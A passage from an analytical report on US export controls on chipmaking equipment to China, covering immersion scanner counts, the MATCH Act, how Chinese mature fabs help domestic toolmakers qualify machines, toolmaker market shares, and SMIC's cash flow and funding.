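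Restrictions on named companies also affected American toolmakers more than foreign ones. Sales by the three American companies to customers already on a list fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron, which mostly don't need US licences, more than tripled theirs.

The sales data show who bought equipment and how much they spent, but not where each machine is installed or what it makes. The committee infers from what the machines can do that Chinese companies "could be diverting" scanners to advanced production. The lithography figures also cover every fab in China, including those of memory makers and possibly foreign-owned fabs. State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China, so foreign-owned and private Chinese companies together provided at most 31%.

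The committee describes the growth of China's advanced logic capacity since 2020 as limited, even though scanner purchases soared. This suggests that most of the new scanners were not making advanced logic chips.

### How many immersion scanners China has

*Lithography War* estimated that about 350 advanced immersion scanners were operating in China, and the American Enterprise Institute put the number at "several hundred". Neither figure comes from a published count, but both can be roughly checked against sales data.

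ASML sold 129 immersion scanners in 2024, so China's 70% share was about 90. If ASML sold about as many in 2023, China's 45% share that year was nearly 60. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), written testimony to a House subcommittee, gives 15 to 20 a year for China in 2021 and 2022. The total for the four years is 180 to 190 scanners. For an estimate of 350 to be right, the other 160 or so would have to be machines bought before 2021 or after 2024, or machines from Japan's Nikon. That estimate is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by dozens.

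7nm production needs few of these scanners, so the exact size of the fleet matters less. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that an NXT:1980-series scanner running nonstop could make at most 2.4 million passes a year. At half that rate and 100 passes per wafer, one scanner could print 12,000 7nm wafers a year. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's 2026 capacity for 7nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month, which would take about 60 scanners, or a sixth of a fleet of 350.

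By the same calculation, the 90 scanners China bought in 2024 could print about 1.1 million 7nm wafers a year. The institute estimates "several million", but that would require running the machines almost nonstop or printing many layers on other scanners. Even 1.1 million is one and a half times SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

China already seems to have enough immersion scanners to make several times as many 7nm wafers as it does now, if it took them off other work. Something other than the number of scanners is therefore probably limiting 7nm production, such as poor yields, a shortage of other machines or a lack of engineers who can run the process. A ban on new immersion scanners would stop the fleet from growing, but to cut current output it would also have to stop existing machines from working.

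### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed banning sales of every immersion scanner to China, whatever its accuracy, and restricting servicing. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would also ban sales of cobalt deposition machines and some specialised etchers. Senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), 11 days later.

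The House bill also singles out five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would cut off nearly all foreign equipment and servicing to any fab they own or control, even one that makes only mature chips. This cutoff would do far more damage to SMIC and Hua Hong than the scanner ban, because most of their capacity is for mature chips.

The bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they don't, the United States would claim authority over their companies' exports on the grounds that the machines contain American parts or chips made with American technology.

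Before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill, its sponsor offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 more | 240 days, plus up to 60 more |
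| Licences to sell banned equipment | Refused | Refused by default |
| Servicing scanners at Chinese-owned mature fabs | Banned | Allowed with a licence |

*The last row leaves out fabs covered by the stricter rules for particular companies.*

Both versions exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, and both would expire after five years. The substitute is less clear about mature fabs at the three companies it singles out, because its wording could cover every fab they own or only those already under US restrictions.

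The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Reports since then differ on its terms. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists only three chipmakers, as in the substitute, but reports that allies would have 150 days, as in the original. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) also reported 150 days in late November.

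The act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers had moved three export-control measures aimed at China into that bill by mid-July. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to go into the final package. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, since a 凤凰网 article from the week before, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), had described a plan to attach it. But the act was not law as of 4 December, and its final terms were still uncertain.

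### Whether only country-wide limits can work

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, argues that lists of companies can't keep up with how quickly Chinese groups build fabs and set up subsidiaries. In November 2025, McGuire noted that SMIC's new fabs in Beijing, Lingang and Tianjin were not on the Entity List. The fabs are officially for 28nm chips, but McGuire told a subcommittee there was evidence of work "well below" 28nm, without describing that evidence. With a country-wide control, nobody has to find out who owns a fab or what it makes.

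The main alternative is to keep selling to mature fabs and check on them. The Select Committee recommended routine inspections and location tracking for any equipment that remains legal to sell. These measures could reveal that a machine had moved or that a fab had switched to 7nm, but they wouldn't stop a company from sending its 28nm orders to a new fab and using its old scanners for advanced chips. Only a limit on the company's total equipment would prevent that, so McGuire's case is strongest on this point.

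China already has enough scanners to make many more 7nm chips, so a ban on selling it more might make little difference for several years. A ban on servicing would matter sooner, but people disagree about how much. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its scanners running without ASML. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. ChinaTalk points out that most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could keep doing the same work for another employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, especially the lasers that produce the light, although a Beijing company makes lasers that might serve as substitutes.

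ASML says a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网. The company has a lot to lose, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year and up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its argument seems stronger for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges that Chinese machines are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese lithography machines are much further behind, so a ban on scanners would hurt Chinese chipmakers for longer.

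The Select Committee replies that a ban wouldn't speed up China's toolmakers, because China already gives them about as much money as they can use. But toolmakers also need fabs to test their machines and help improve them. Many Chinese fabs prefer ASML's scanners while they can get them, and a ban would give those fabs a strong reason to test and improve Chinese ones.

The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China, but it objects to the US bill mainly because it says it must make such decisions itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise"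 and that the EU's trade commissioner also raised serious concerns.

The United States has tried to bind its allies this way before. According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the order within months. ASML is easier to pressure because it relies on American components, including light sources made in California. But chipmakers in the United States and Taiwan rely on ASML, so cutting off its supply of those components would hurt them too. Washington is more likely to use the threat to get a deal with the Dutch than to carry it out in full.

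### What a ban would cost buyers of mature chips

There seems to be no published estimate of how a country-wide ban would affect the supply of ordinary chips. The effect would depend on how much equipment the ban covered and whether it also stopped servicing.

A ban on selling immersion scanners would mainly affect new lines at about 40nm and below. SEMI China forecasts that China's share of world capacity between 22nm and 40nm will rise from 37% in 2026 to 42% in 2028. If the ban stopped all of that expansion and nobody else built more to compensate, world capacity at those nodes would be about 8–10% lower in 2028 than forecast. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese fabs have stockpiled scanners. The ban would have little effect on older power chips and display drivers, because dry scanners can print them.

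The shortage would affect buyers in China first, because Chinese foundries sell most of their chips at home. Those buyers would then order more from foreign foundries, which would raise prices elsewhere. Other companies could eventually build the missing fabs, and Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, expected that shutting China out might cause "a temporary hiccup" until they did. But a new fab takes years to build, and large foreign foundries have been moving away from mature chips.

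McGuire and the Select Committee want to go further and restrict every machine that can process 300mm wafers. That would affect new lines at 90nm and below, including many for car and industrial chips. McGuire sees slower mature-node growth as a benefit because it would keep other countries from depending on Chinese chips. Buyers would still pay more until other suppliers caught up.

A ban on servicing could do much more harm than a ban on sales, which affects only future capacity. Without servicing, scanners that already make mature chips could start to fail, and Chinese-owned fabs have a large share of the world's capacity between 22nm and 40nm. The United States could avoid much of this damage by granting servicing licences to mature fabs, as the substitute would allow. But it would then have to work out which fabs were making only mature chips, which is the problem that country-wide controls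 are supposed to avoid.

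## How mature fabs help Chinese toolmakers improve their machines

A ban on foreign equipment would hurt Chinese chipmakers less if they could buy equally good machines at home. Chinese toolmakers need a working fab to test whether a machine can run for months without ruining wafers, and China's new mature fabs give them many more chances to do so.

### How a fab tests a new machine

Before a fab uses a machine in volume production, it puts the machine through trials called tool qualification. Practice varies between companies, but for an etching machine the trials go roughly like this:

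1. The fab runs trial wafers, at first blank ones and then ones with test patterns. Engineers measure how deeply the machine cuts, how much the depth varies across the wafer and how many particles it leaves behind.
2. Engineers split a batch of real wafers between the new machine and the one the fab already uses. They keep every other step the same and compare the finished chips.
3. The new machine processes production wafers for weeks or months, while the fab logs every stoppage, worn part and drift in the results.
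4. The toolmaker uses these fault reports to redesign parts or rewrite software. After a big change, the trials start again.
5. The fab accepts the machine and, if it keeps working, orders more. Repeat orders test whether the toolmaker can build ten machines that all behave like the first.

Showing that a machine is reliable takes a long run and a lot of wafers. If a machine processes n wafers without ruining any, the fab can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it ruins fewer than one wafer in 10,000, the machine has to process about 30,000 without a failure. That takes six weeks at 20,000 wafers a month, and longer if the machine ruins even one. Toolmakers don't have that many wafers to spare in their own workshops. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found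 that a toolmaker needs years of work with fabs to reach the yield and speed that chipmakers demand.

### Why a mature fab is a cheaper place to fail

A 28nm wafer takes about 40 days to make, compared with more than 80 days for a 7nm wafer, so a machine that ruins a 28nm wafer destroys less work, and the toolmaker learns the results of each fix about twice as fast. Chinese AI chip designers are also queuing for 7nm wafers, so an advanced fab gives up scarcer output when it lends production time to an unproven machine.

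New fabs are particularly useful to toolmakers. A running fab has little reason to replace a machine that works, but a new fab has to install a machine at every position on the line and test them all anyway.

Trials cost a fab least when it has idle capacity, as many mature fabs did in 2023 and 2024. By late 2026 SMIC's fabs were almost full, so a failed trial could make SMIC lose an order. But a worldwide shortage of equipment now helps the toolmakers. According to the Korean newspaper article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), the shortage has led more Chinese companies to look for machines at home.

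### Why Chinese fabs began to accept worse machines

For years, Chinese toolmakers gained little from these advantages because even mature fabs preferred foreign equipment. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that fabs like SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the export restrictions of 2023 (Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025).

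The fabs' reluctance made commercial sense. A fab that tests a new machine pays for the ruined wafers, while the toolmaker and its later customers get much of the benefit. Export controls gave the fab its own reason to run the tests, because a working Chinese machine would protect it if it lost its foreign supplier. If that loss would cost the fab $20 million and the fab puts the chance of it at 10%, it should accept up to $2 million in extra costs to get that protection.

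This reasoning applies even to mature fabs that can still buy foreign machines, because the United States could restrict those purchases later. Chinese memory makers have already lost some foreign servicing. Daily Sabah reports that Naura developed electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place during processing, to replace worn ones in machines that Lam Research could no longer service.

China planned to start with mature nodes before the export controls began. Its 2015 industrial policy set targets of 50% domestic equipment for 90nm to 32nm processes by 2020 and 30% for 20nm to 14nm processes by 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. But Chinese toolmakers held only 6% of their entire home market in 2020, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The targets apparently achieved little while fabs had no reason to cooperate with domestic toolmakers.

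### The requirement to buy half at home

In late 2025, three people told Reuters that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show, through their purchasing tenders, that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. One of the three said officials prefer a share well above 50% and eventually want fabs to use only domestic machines.

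The government has not published the rule, and later reports add little confirmation because they mostly repeat Reuters. Chipmakers' plans are at least consistent with the rule. At the third Wuhan fab of YMTC, China's main maker of NAND flash memory, the share of Chinese tools has passed 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports a target of up to 70% for the company's fourth fab.

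Officials apply the rule most strictly to mature lines and temporarily exempt advanced ones, according to *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* (Tom's Hardware). In effect, this makes mature fabs the main test sites for Chinese machines and lets advanced fabs wait for better ones.

One of Reuters' sources said the requirement had sped up Naura's progress in etching. It may well have sped up trials, but Naura must have done most of the design work earlier, because chipmakers had heard about the requirement only "in recent months" and Naura had already put etchers into use at 14nm.

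A guaranteed half of the market could also make toolmakers complacent, though there is little sign of that yet. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve. If these companies could sell anything they made, they would probably have raised their prices.

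### How much of the market Chinese toolmakers have

The House Select Committee on the CCP put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023. For 2025, the research firm MIR estimated their share of spending on wafer-processing equipment at 21%, about double the 10% of 2021, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). The Chinese research firm Jiwei estimated 23%, according to 이. These estimates don't all cover the same equipment.

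Many articles give a higher figure of 35% for 2025, up from 25% in 2024. This is more likely the share of machines installed that year, although it has been described as the share of all machines in Chinese fabs. The share of all machines could hardly change that quickly. If the number of machines grew by a fifth in 2025, 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese, even though Chinese toolmakers received only 23% of the money. If 35% is instead the share of machines installed in 2025, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one.

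The same price gap affects the 50% rule, since the reports don't say whether officials measure the share by number of machines or by spending. A fab that bought equal numbers of Chinese and foreign machines at those average prices would spend about 36% of its budget on Chinese ones.

The share has probably kept rising in 2026, though there is no full-year figure yet. The toolmakers' revenue grew much faster than China's equipment market, which 芯智讯 says grew by 7% in the first quarter.

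Progress varies a great deal by type of machine:

| Type of machine | Share of world sales | Share of sales in China | Share in China, industry association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | Over 30% | – |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% | Over 40% (etching) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | – | About 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Under 5% | 18% |

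*Chinese toolmakers' shares in 2025.*

The world shares come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), a CSET analysis. The next column comes from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). The last column comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026).

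CSET's and Yole's figures are roughly consistent. China buys about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost everything at home, their 10.2% of world sales in etching and cleaning is about 28% of the Chinese market, close to Yole's estimate. By the same calculation, they have only about 0.5% of Chinese lithography sales, so the association's 18% can't be a share of spending on scanners for making chips. The association may have counted machines instead of money, or included the much coarser scanners used to package finished chips. Yole says Chinese lithography companies mostly make these packaging scanners.

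#### Cleaning

Chinese toolmakers had early success with cleaning machines. According to MIR, their share of the home market for these machines rose from 23% in 2021 to 30% in 2025, helped by ACM Research's Shanghai business. Analysts cited by Daily Sabah estimate that China is about 50% self-sufficient in cleaning and resist-removal equipment combined. ACM has also found customers outside China. The House Select Committee on the CCP noted with concern that a chipmaker with operations in the United States had bought ACM machines and certified them for its production line.

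#### Etching and deposition

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share faster in etching, from 10% of the home market in 2021 to 37% in 2025, by MIR's estimate. Naura and AMEC, a smaller toolmaker that specialises in etching, led this growth. In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose 30% to 16 billion yuan, and AMEC's rose 44% to 5 billion.

Chinese toolmakers can have a large share of sales in one kind of deposition and still be weak in another that 7nm production needs. CSET's 2025 analysis of the equipment market found that Naura had 10% of world sales in physical vapour deposition, which is mainly used for metal films. But in atomic layer deposition, a slow method that coats transistor fins evenly, all Chinese companies together had less than 1% in 2024. A 28nm line with high-k gates uses some atomic layer deposition, but a 7nm line depends on it far more.

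#### Inspection

Chinese toolmakers are still weak in inspection, which limits their progress with other equipment. A fab needs good inspection machines to judge whether a new etcher is as good as the old one. Mature fabs can still import these machines, and are probably using them to test Chinese tools.

### Whether success at 28nm leads to 7nm

These shares don't separate machines sold to mature fabs from those sold to advanced ones. Yole Group reports faster gains at mature nodes, but sales to mature fabs help with 7nm only if toolmakers can apply what they learn from them.

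Some of what toolmakers learn in mature fabs should carry over to their advanced machines. Toolmakers often build several models on the same platform, with the same robots, pumps and control software. A robot that scratches wafers will do so at any node, so a toolmaker can fix the fault on a 28nm line before it sells a 7nm version of the machine. But it can't learn in a mature fab how to meet tolerances that the fab's chips don't need.

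Naura provides the best example of a machine moving towards more advanced nodes. According to Daily Sabah, Naura's etchers went into use at 14nm, and SMIC was testing them on a 7nm line in December 2025. But 14nm is already an advanced node with fin-shaped transistors, so this mostly shows that 14nm experience helps at 7nm. Naura's oxidation and diffusion furnaces also reportedly make up more than 60% of such equipment on SMIC's mature 28nm lines. But furnaces heat wafers and etchers remove material from them, so success with one is little evidence of success with the other. A stronger example would be a single Naura etcher that SMIC accepted at 28nm, then 14nm, then 7nm.

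AMEC followed a different path. Its founder, Gerald Yin, had worked on etching in the United States, and van Gerven reports that TSMC has begun validating AMEC's 5nm etchers. If the etchers pass, AMEC will have learned much of what matters at 5nm from a leading foreign foundry, and Chinese mature fabs will have helped a little at most.

Memory makers may have helped even more. NAND flash stacks memory cells in layers, so an etcher has to cut very deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. Naura supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers, well above the 128 layers at which US rules treat NAND as advanced. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* attributes much of 2026's new demand for etching, deposition and polishing machines to YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT. @leonliao, who writes the newsletter *China as a System*, expects CXMT's expansion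 to give Chinese toolmakers a major opportunity to test their equipment in mass production.

*China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC's advanced lines still depend partly on foreign machines. But memory fabs have many of the same advantages as mature fabs for testing new machines. They make huge numbers of identical chips, which can include spare cells to replace faulty ones. They also need more precise machines than most mature fabs do.

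The role of mature fabs is harder to isolate for polishing machines. CSET found that the Chinese share of world sales rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to one company, Hwatsing. Hwatsing's annual report lists SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT as users of its machines, and CSET says this use is helping Hwatsing's research. Because these customers include both mature foundries and memory makers, the list doesn't show which group helped more. The sevenfold rise in one year does suggest that the export controls mattered, since it is more likely to have come from customers switching suppliers than from better machines.

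Chinese companies have also gained market share by buying foreign toolmakers. In 2024, China and Japan tied for the lead in machines that strip off resist with plasma, each with 35% of world sales. The main Chinese-owned supplier is Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier may be the clearest case of a company developing machines directly for advanced chips. It has been working with Huali on 7nm production. CSET's data leave out machines that a conglomerate makes only for its own use, so market shares may not reflect much of what SiCarrier and Huawei have achieved.

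These cases suggest that mature fabs mainly help Chinese toolmakers make reliable machines and earn repeat orders. Memory makers and advanced fabs probably do more to make the machines precise enough for 7nm. Mature fabs would still be useful to advanced chipmaking, because advanced fabs need machines that are reliable as well as precise.

### Chinese immersion scanners

Mature fabs have helped least with lithography. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), China's best-known scanner company, had about 4% of world sales of i-line scanners in 2024. These scanners use 365nm ultraviolet light and print only the coarser layers of a chip. China's industrial plan had called for a domestic immersion scanner before 2025, but in October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP found no commercially viable one.

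In July 2026, Reuters reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion scanners. The Straits Times ran the story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate that began testing a prototype in 2025. It reportedly planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source expected the machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's.

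At the end of October, Chiu (2026) judged the scanners "not yet production-ready" in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. JP Morgan analysts likewise said that a handful of machines was very different from a product for volume manufacturing, which needs good yield, accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of runs.

#### Alignment accuracy

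A scanner lines up each new pattern with an earlier one, and a separate machine then measures the overlay error, as ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* explains.

Suppose a fab uses two exposures to print lines 20nm wide with 20nm gaps between them. If the second exposure is 2nm off, the gaps alternate between 18nm and 22nm. If it is 8nm off, they alternate between 12nm and 28nm, and the chip may not work. A 28nm process prints its tightest wires in one exposure, so misalignment between exposures can't change the gaps between them. The wires have to line up with features in the layers above and below, but those features are larger too, so they tolerate more misalignment. A scanner that isn't accurate enough for multiple patterning could therefore still be useful on a 28nm line.

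#### Throughput

No other company's scanners match the resolution or throughput of ASML's, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Accuracy is harder to maintain at higher speeds because the table that carries the wafer has to accelerate, stop vibrating and follow its path to within about a nanometre. A prototype that aligns wafers well at 50 an hour may not do so at 250.

#### Uptime

A scanner also has to run reliably. If it runs 60% of the time instead of 90%, the fab loses a third of its output from that machine. Unplanned stops can also create rework, because wafers coated with resist have to be exposed soon afterward, or engineers may have to strip and recoat them. Toolmakers find many of the causes of these stops only by running machines for months, so mature fabs can help most with uptime.

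If all 20 scanners planned for 2027 worked as well as ASML's, they could print about 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm, a third of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. At half the speed and with two-thirds of the uptime, they could print fewer than 7,000, and only if they were accurate enough for 7nm.

#### Parts, materials and forecasts

*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in November that SMEE had shown new scanners and was moving them into volume production. SMEE says that over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners are Chinese. Local sourcing would protect SMEE from controls on parts, but the figure doesn't show how well the scanners work, and the other 10% could include the hardest parts to make. ASML itself relies on one German company, Zeiss, for its lenses. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the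 market for immersion resist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reports that in June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production of Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. James forecasts the first viable scanner capable of 7nm in 2038. Aishengna's plans came as a surprise so soon after the June forecast, but that forecast could still be right because 20 machines a year for testing is not commercial scale.

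#### Whether fabs will give Chinese scanners a chance

@lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer who opposes a servicing ban, thinks Chinese scanners will not be used enough to improve while ASML's are on sale. The engineer considers the immersion scanners made by Japan's Nikon as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. On this view, selling China some older ASML scanners keeps Chinese ones out of fabs for good. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Aishengna could take over the work, copy the parts and learn from data that only ASML sees now.

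Chiu argues the opposite, that foreign servicing speeds up China's progress. The two views could both be partly right. A fab can test a Chinese scanner only if its other machines are running, so servicing helps with trials. But a fab with well-maintained ASML scanners has less need for the Chinese one to succeed.

The Nikon comparison probably understates the Chinese government's influence over which scanners fabs buy. Nikon had to persuade fabs that were free to choose, while SMIC and Hua Hong need official approval to expand and have reason to fear losing ASML as a supplier. They may take Aishengna's scanners even if ASML's are better, though it is less certain that they would use them to make wafers for paying customers.

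Chinese scanners could help with advanced chips without printing the hardest 7nm layers. If they could print 28nm wafers reliably, SMIC could move that work to them and use more of its ASML scanners for 7nm. They might also print some upper wiring layers of 7nm chips, which need only one exposure each. Engineers would then have to match the scanners closely, because each lens distorts the pattern slightly differently and the layers have to line up.

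## Whether mature-node sales pay for advanced fabs

Equipment for a 7nm line costs about $160 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would require roughly $9.6 billion of equipment. Sales of mature chips are a plausible source of that money because these chips fill most of SMIC's capacity. Alternatively, the Chinese state might be paying for both mature and advanced fabs, or the mature fabs might be taking money and engineers that the advanced ones need.

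### How cash moves through a foundry

A foundry's operating cash flow is the money it collects from customers minus tax, interest and running costs such as wages, silicon, chemicals and electricity. Its capital spending is the money it spends on machines and buildings. If capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, the foundry has to borrow, bring in new shareholders or use its savings.

Profit differs from cash flow, mainly because of depreciation. When a foundry buys a machine, it pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the machine to last. A fast-growing fab can therefore report rising profits while its cash shortfall grows.

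Suppose a fab starts with $1 billion of new machines and writes them off over five years, at $200 million a year. It keeps buying more machines as its sales grow:

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 520 |
| Running costs | 180 | 220 |
| Depreciation | 200 | 260 |
| Profit | 20 | 40 |
| Operating cash flow | 220 | 300 |
| New machines | 300 | 500 |
| Cash shortfall | 80 | 200 |

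*The example ignores tax, interest and late payments.*

The fab's profit doubles, but its cash shortfall grows from $80 million to $200 million. After five years, depreciation on the first machines ends, so annual profit rises by $200 million even though no extra cash comes in.

Cash also depends on when customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from Chinese customers, and profit attributable to its shareholders rose 123.4% from a year earlier. But its operating cash flow fell to $1.18 billion from $2.52 billion the quarter before, according to 凤凰网财经. Over the quarter, the amount customers and others owed SMIC rose by about $0.8 billion, and its inventory of materials and wafers grew by almost $0.5 billion.

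### SMIC's cash since 2021

The annual figures below come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). The 2026 figures combine a second-quarter filing by SMIC (2026) with 凤凰网财经's report on the third quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the chips, which includes depreciation.

| $ billion | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share covered by operations | New money from outside shareholders | Debt at end |
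|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.44 | 30.8% | 3.01 | 4.12 | 73% | – | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 7.27 | 38.0% | 5.35 | 6.17 | 87% | about 1.1 | 8.0 |
| 2023 | 6.32 | 19.3% | 3.36 | 7.63 | 44% | about 0.7 | 9.6 |
| 2024 | 8.03 | 18.0% | 3.18 | 7.66 | 41% | 0.28 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 9.33 | 21.0% | 3.19 | 8.40 | 38% | 1.92 | 12.6 |
| Jan–Sep 2026 | 8.70 | 25.5% | 4.39 | 4.49 | 98% | 1.79 by June | 14.9 |
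| Q3 2026 alone | 3.19 | 29.9% | 1.18 | 1.09 | 108% | – | 14.9 |

*Outside shareholders are investors, mostly state funds, that own parts of SMIC's fab companies. Their 2022 and 2023 payments are estimates from the growth in their equity. Annual debt figures leave out a $600 million bond that SMIC repaid in 2025. Capital spending is cash paid for plant and equipment up to 2025 and SMIC's own, slightly different measure for 2026.*

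From 2021 to 2025, SMIC's operations generated $18.1 billion in cash, which covered 53% of the $34.0 billion it spent on plant and equipment. The shortfall from 2022 to 2025 was $14.8 billion. Over those four years, SMIC's loans grew by about $6.9 billion, outside shareholders put in around $4 billion, and SMIC drew down its cash and deposits by about $4.6 billion. These sources add up to slightly more than the shortfall, mostly because SMIC also had to repay a bond.

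The 2023 chip market slump was the clearest test of whether SMIC's investment depends on its sales. SMIC's operating cash flow fell by 37%, but its capital spending rose by 24%, which would not have been possible if it could only invest what it earned.

In the first nine months of 2026, SMIC's operating cash flow more than doubled from a year earlier, which the company attributed to more cash from sales (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). This cash flow almost covered SMIC's capital spending over the period, but it may not do so for the full year. TrendForce reported that SMIC spent $8.1 billion in 2025 by its own measure and planned about the same for 2026, which would require spending $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter.

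SMIC also put $2.26 billion into associates in the second and third quarters. These are companies it influences but doesn't control, so their spending on machines doesn't appear in its figures. SMIC has not named the recipients. If this money also counts as investment, money from operations covered only 65% of the total.

### What the accounts can show about advanced chips

SMIC reports its results as a single business segment, without separating mature chips from advanced ones, so outsiders cannot calculate what its mature chips earn. Its accounts do put some limits on estimates of those earnings.

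SMIC makes its advanced chips on 300mm wafers, so all its 200mm wafer revenue comes from mature chips. The 200mm wafers brought in about $2.0 billion in 2025, or 22.9% of wafer revenue. Advanced chips therefore can't have brought in more than about 77%, though this limit is too loose to be very useful.

SMIC's customer figures allow a tighter estimate of its advanced sales. Its largest customer provided 8.0% of revenue in 2025, so Huawei provided at most that much if SMIC counts it as one customer. By 钛媒体's count, Huawei is taking 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. If Huawei's share of advanced sales was the same in 2025, and it bought few mature chips, those sales came to at most about 19% of SMIC's revenue, or $1.7 billion. But even at an average of 30,000 advanced wafers a month, that is only $4,800 per wafer, a low price for scarce wafers that spend twice as long in the fab as 28nm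 ones. Huawei may buy through several companies that SMIC counts as separate customers, in which case advanced sales could be much larger.

SMIC North, a Beijing subsidiary that runs an older fab, earned most of the 2024 profit of the five large fab companies that SMIC shares with outside investors. It makes chips between 65nm and 24nm, according to Caixin Global (2025). Yicai Global's *SMIC Clears Regulatory Hurdle for China’s Biggest Chip Foundry Acquisition* reports that its net profit rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion yuan, or about $240 million, in 2024. SMIC gives the five companies' combined profit for 2024 as $290 million, so the other four earned only about $50 million between them. Three of those four run new mature fabs, and the fourth is SMIC's main advanced manufacturer.

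That small total could include large profits from advanced chipmaking offset by losses at the new mature fabs, or the reverse. Either way, the established mature fab earned most of the group's profit from these five companies.

### Who pays for SMIC's advanced fab

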